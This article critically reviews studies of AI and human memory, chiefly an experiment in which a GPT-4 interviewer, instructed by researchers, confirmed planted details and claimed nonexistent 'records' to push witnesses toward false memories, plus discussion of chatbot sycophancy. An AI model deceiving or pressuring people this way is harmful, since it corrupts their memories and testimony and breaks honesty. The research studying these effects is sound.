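Resonance is the journal from Zulfikar's master's thesis. When a user logs an event from the past day, GPT-4 chooses a positive emotion the user might feel in the future and writes a two-sentence suggestion that draws on the five most similar earlier entries. In the paper's example, a user has written about a camping trip and a grandfather's telescope. After the user logs watching a space documentary with a partner, Resonance suggests a stargazing picnic. The user imagines the picnic for 30 seconds and describes the scene.

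Zulfikar and colleagues tested this for two weeks with 55 people, of whom 28 used Resonance and 27 kept the same journal without the AI. Average scores on a 24-point depression questionnaire fell from 6.11 to 4.96 with Resonance and barely changed without it (6.11 to 6.14). The fall was statistically significant, but that alone does not show that the two groups differed significantly. Positive mood during a session rose significantly only in the group without AI. Resonance users' mood improved more when they thought they would act on the suggestion, though they did not always expect to.

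The suggestions quote only positive moments from the journal. Someone who keeps rereading the happy parts of a difficult holiday may come to remember it as better than it was. Zulfikar and colleagues acknowledge that a system like Resonance could unintentionally distort the memories its users log, but they did not test whether Resonance had done so.

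## The witness interview experiment: a chatbot that planted false memories

According to the contribution statement by Chan and colleagues, the three lead authors, Chan, Pataranutaporn and Suri, conceived and designed the robbery experiment. Zulfikar helped them implement it, conduct it and analyze the results, while Maes and Loftus supervised. The statement does not break down the work further. Suri, who wrote his bachelor's thesis on the experiment, says in *AI and False Memories (Bachelor’s Thesis)* that he led the implementation and developed the chatbot interfaces, so Zulfikar probably played a supporting part in the programming.

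### Leading questions before chatbots

The method comes from Loftus's work in the 1970s on questions that take something for granted. "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" assumes there was a school bus, and someone thinking about the children may accept the bus without noticing. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), Loftus tested whether such assumptions end up in memory.

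In one experiment, 150 students watched a short video of a car accident. Loftus asked half of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn, although the video showed no barn. She asked the others about the car's speed without mentioning a barn. A week later, 13 people in the first group (17.3 percent) said they had seen a barn, compared with 2 in the second (2.7 percent).

The barn result helped her decide between two explanations of an earlier finding. Mentioning a real stop sign in a question had raised the share of people who reported seeing it from 35 to 53 percent. The question might have strengthened an existing memory, or it might have led people to reconstruct the scene with a stop sign in it. Nobody had a memory of the barn to strengthen, so that result supports reconstruction.

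People might also simply repeat what they read in the questionnaire. Loftus checked this with a film of eight demonstrators disrupting a class. Students whose questionnaire mentioned twelve demonstrators later recalled 8.85 on average, and those whose questionnaire mentioned four recalled 6.40. The gap narrowed but remained when she excluded everyone who had repeated the exact number they read.

Her last experiment is the closest to the chatbot study. Three groups of 50 people watched a film. One group then answered questions that assumed the film included five details it didn't, a second answered direct questions about those details, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?", and a third answered neither kind. A week later, Loftus asked everyone the direct questions. The third group wrongly said yes 8.4 percent of the time. Earlier direct questions nearly doubled that rate to 15.6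 percent, and questions that assumed the details were there raised it to 29.2 percent.

### The robbery and the four groups

Chan and colleagues recruited 200 people online and told them the study was about what happens when people view video coverage of a crime. Participants watched two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of an armed robbery at a store, without being able to pause it, and then played Pac-Man for the same length of time. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups.

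The control group had no interview. The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading, on an online form. In the third group, a pre-scripted chatbot that the researchers introduced as an AI police chatbot asked the same questions one at a time and gave no feedback. In the fourth, a generative chatbot asked the same questions and used GPT-4 to respond to each answer.

After another short break, all participants answered 25 follow-up questions on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Five of the questions were directly about the false details, and an answer above 4 to any of these five counted as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants answered the same questions again.

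One misleading question asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. In an exchange the researchers quote, the participant typed "yes". The chatbot replied that this was correct, added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and possibly their faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail.

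The participant had now read about the car three times, once in the question and twice in the reply. Repetition like this makes a false detail more convincing. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of fifty years of research on the misinformation effect, describes a study in which people accepted a detail more often after encountering it three times than after encountering it once.

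### False memories at once and after a week

| Group | False memories at once | After a week | Confidence at once (0–3) | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 | 1.12 |

The percentages are shares of answers rather than people. Each group gave 250 answers to the five critical follow-up questions in the first session, of which 27 were false in the control group and 91 in the generative chatbot group. Chan and colleagues sometimes write that the chatbot misled 36.4 percent of users, and the same error appears on Suri's page. The share of people with at least one false memory must be higher, unless everyone the chatbot misled accepted all five details.

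In the first session, the generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the survey (p = 0.012) or the pre-scripted chatbot (p = 0.040). The pre-scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey (p = 0.59), so there is no good evidence that putting the questions in a chat window made them more misleading. The summary in Loftus and colleagues' review, that AI chatbots produced more false memories than conventional interviewing, is too broad. Only the generative chatbot did, and the comparison was with an online form rather than a conventional interview.

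The generative chatbot produced 3.4 times as many false memories as the control condition in the first session but only 1.8 times as many a week later, because the control group's false memories had increased. By then the chatbot no longer differed significantly from the survey (p = 0.15) or the pre-scripted chatbot (p = 0.10). Chan and colleagues emphasize that the false memories it produced persisted, and the chatbot group's average held steady. But only the first session provides evidence that a generative chatbot misleads people more than a form with the same questions.

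The control group's false memories nearly doubled although nobody had interviewed them. The researchers suggest that people confused the video with later suggestions or their own imagination. The follow-up questionnaire is a likely source of the suggestions because it had asked everyone in the first session whether they saw the robbers arrive by car. In Loftus's last experiment, direct questions alone increased false memories.

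After a week, the survey group's result was 29.2 percent, coincidentally the same as in Loftus's experiment, but the effect of misleading questions was smaller in the robbery study. Loftus's misleading questions raised errors by about 21 percentage points compared with no critical questions, and by about 14 points compared with direct ones. In the robbery study, where even the control group had answered direct questions, the difference was about 9 points and not statistically significant.

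The confidence scores are harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues subtracted 4 from each answer that counted as a false memory, so every false memory scored 1, 2 or 3. Three of the four groups averaged less than 1, so the averages must have included zeros, most likely for people who had no false memories.

If so, the score mixes how sure people were with how many were misled. Suppose everyone with a false memory scores 2 and everyone else scores 0. A group where a quarter of people have a false memory will average 0.5, and a group where half do will average 1.0, though nobody in the second group is any surer. The chatbot's apparent doubling of confidence, from 0.48 to 1.02, could have arisen this way. Confidence in true memories, which was about the same in all four groups, is less affected by this problem because nearly everyone has some true memories to rate.

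### What the chatbot's instructions did

The researchers, not the generative chatbot, made up the car. They wrote the misleading questions and instructed GPT-4 to call an answer "in line with the evidence" if it matched either the truth or the planted detail. If an answer contradicted the facts, GPT-4 was to use phrases such as "not consistent with what most people said". The experiment therefore measures how well a deceptive interviewer works and does not estimate how often an ordinary chatbot would confirm a nonexistent car.

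Chan and colleagues attribute part of the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. The car exchange resembles this, but in another exchange they quote, the chatbot challenged the participant's answer. It asked about a robber with a tattoo, although no robber had one, and the participant was unsure. The chatbot replied that the answer did not match "the records we have" and that only a few people had noticed the detail. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

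When the participant doubted the false detail about the tattoo, the chatbot kept insisting on it and claimed to have evidence. A sycophantic chatbot would have dropped it. Sycophancy is a danger when a witness makes an honest mistake and the chatbot agrees. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) describes a similar loop that researchers have proposed for chatbot users with delusions, in which the user offers a false idea, the chatbot validates it and the user becomes more convinced. It also notes that earlier evidence had not ruled out the possibility that such beliefs would have grown whatever the chatbot replied.

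The study also cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the LLM's wording, because no group received scripted confirmation. A program that replied "Correct, that matches the evidence" to every wrong answer might have produced as many false memories. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which human interviewers increased false memories by confirming false answers. Their own study had no group with a human interviewer, so it cannot show whether a chatbot is any worse than a police officer who gives the same feedback.

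The chatbot's questions were fixed, and the LLM wrote only the feedback. A Fortune article, which MIT News excerpted, overstated the LLM's role by suggesting that the chatbot's power came from basing each question on earlier answers.

It is also unclear how many of the false answers were memories. If a police chatbot says that the records show a tattoo, a participant may reasonably infer that there was one and choose 5 out of 7 without being able to picture it. Participants answered follow-up questions about what they saw, but not about whether they remembered seeing it or had inferred it.

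The same problem affects "Lost in the Mall", the 1995 study in which Loftus and a colleague led about a quarter of 24 participants to fully or partly remember an invented childhood episode of getting lost. Chan and colleagues cite a larger replication in which trained coders judged that 35 percent of participants had formed a false memory. According to *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, only 14 percent of those participants said they remembered the event, while 52 percent believed it had happened.

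Other critics recoded the replication's transcripts and argued that many of the accounts could include real experiences. Loftus and colleagues side with those who replied that false memories normally combine real fragments with invented ones. The dispute has practical consequences because, as Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* reports, defense lawyers have cited the mall study to cast doubt on people who say they were sexually abused.

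In a robbery trial, testimony based on a mistaken belief could do as much harm as testimony based on a false memory. But the two might need different remedies. Witnesses who learn that the chatbot's "records" were invented might withdraw their claim about the tattoo if they had only inferred it from those records, but they might stand by it if they can now picture the tattoo.

### Who was most susceptible

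Before collecting data, Chan and colleagues predicted that age, gender and education would affect how susceptible people were to false memories. None of the three had a significant effect, but the researchers count the prediction as supported because other characteristics did. People with less experience of chatbots had more false memories, as did people with more experience of AI in general and people more interested in crime investigations.

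The researchers suggest that someone can know AI technology well without knowing how chatbots go wrong. That is possible, but the two kinds of experience probably overlap a lot, and a statistical model can give overlapping measures opposite effects that neither would show alone. The result for interest in crime (p = 0.012) is even weaker because the model tested 17 effects, and chance alone would make about one of them significant at the usual threshold. Screening witnesses on any of these characteristics would be premature.

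### Police interviews, therapy and publication

The researchers mainly worry that police, courts or clinics might use generative chatbots without safeguards. A witness may regard the chatbot as an authority, and its detailed replies can seem to confirm what the witness said. Pataranutaporn told a Bloomberg columnist, "People don't usually question their own memory" (MIT Media Lab, *AI doesn’t just lie, it can make you believe it*).

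Chan and colleagues propose explicit warnings and interfaces that encourage critical thinking. Loftus and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies in which warnings given after the misinformation cut its effect by nearly half, though in some studies they had no effect. Warnings that name the false detail work much better than general ones, but police could give them only if they knew which details the chatbot had got wrong, and then they could correct those details instead.

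The researchers also suggest that chatbots might one day induce positive false memories or weaken painful ones, for example in people with post-traumatic stress disorder, though they say this would require extensive ethical consideration. Their experiment offers little evidence that this would work, because they planted small details in participants' memories of a video of strangers and did not try to change anyone's memory of their own life.

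According to Suri's page, the team submitted the paper to the journal Science Advances in August 2024. The MIT Media Lab's project page still lists it as a preprint, while the team's two later studies of AI and false memory have appeared in the proceedings of major conferences. Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and Maes worked on both later studies, with Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok in place of Suri and Zulfikar.

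### Later experiments on AI and false memory

The first of the two, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation. In the study, 180 people read an article. Two groups then read a summary of it, either honest or misleading. Two more discussed it with a chatbot that was either honest or misleading, and a fifth group did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more.

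Including an honest chatbot improves on the robbery study because it shows whether talking to a chatbot causes errors even when the chatbot is not lying. But the misleading chatbot was again designed to deceive. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* lists further limits: the researchers tested memory immediately, and the article had no personal relevance to participants, who had no other source to check it against.

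Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, studied a situation closer to ordinary use. They showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and had them write witness statements with the help of GPT, which had no instructions to deceive. Half the conditions used unmodified GPT, and the other half used a version instructed to follow a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses.

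With the protocol, people who felt they remembered the event clearly tended to recall it more accurately. With default GPT, people who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote, and participants judged the intruder more harshly. The results suggest that instructions matter, but the sample was small and nobody wrote a statement without GPT, so the study cannot show whether GPT made memory better or worse overall.

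In the team's other study, *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs. After a game of Pac-Man, participants saw a second set. Depending on their group, they saw the same photographs, a set in which AI had altered half of them, or five-second AI videos made from either set. One alteration made an unsmiling bride smile. The researchers then asked participants what had been in the originals.

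People in the control group, who saw the unaltered photographs twice, answered 18.9 percent of the critical questions wrongly. The rate was 23.7 percent for videos made from the unaltered photographs, 31.4 percent for altered photographs, and 38.7 percent for videos made from the altered photographs, which is about twice the control rate. Altering the content clearly mattered, but the evidence that animation adds false memories is weaker, because the researchers report no significant difference in false memories between still and moving versions of the same pictures. Animating the altered photographs did significantly reduce the number of correct answers.

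All participants saw the second set under a label saying that the images were enhanced, but the altered ones still misled many of them. No group saw the images without the label, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. A label that identified what had changed might work better, since specific warnings work better than general ones.

The MIT Media Lab page on the three studies concludes that AI has an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. None of the three compared AI with a person doing the same thing by hand. In a 2002 study that Loftus and colleagues describe, researchers showed people doctored photographs of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon, and about half later reported remembering the invented ride. AI most clearly changes how much effort this takes. Anyone with a recent phone can now alter a photograph in seconds, and one chatbot can interview thousands of people.

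AI can also confuse people about their own work without deceiving them. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with ideas and wrote about them, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes alone. A week later, they were worse at remembering which ideas and sentences were theirs if they had used AI. They did worst when the idea had come from one source and the sentence from the other. A witness who drafts a statement with a chatbot could have the same difficulty and swear to a detail that the chatbot supplied.

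Police already use AI to write incident reports, so officers and witnesses can encounter its errors there too. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report about it. Errors in the report impaired participants' memory of the incident and influenced how they perceived it. Having readers actively look for errors or showing them body-camera footage largely prevented these effects. Both safeguards gave people a reason or a means to check the report, which participants in the robbery study lacked.

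A chatbot can also help a witness remember. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested one that asks brief, systematic questions soon after an event, when an officer may not be available. People who gave it a first account remembered more in a later interview with a human. Recalling an event early can strengthen memory of it. ChatCharlie collected what witnesses remembered, whereas GPT-4 in the robbery study was instructed to tell witnesses whether they were right.
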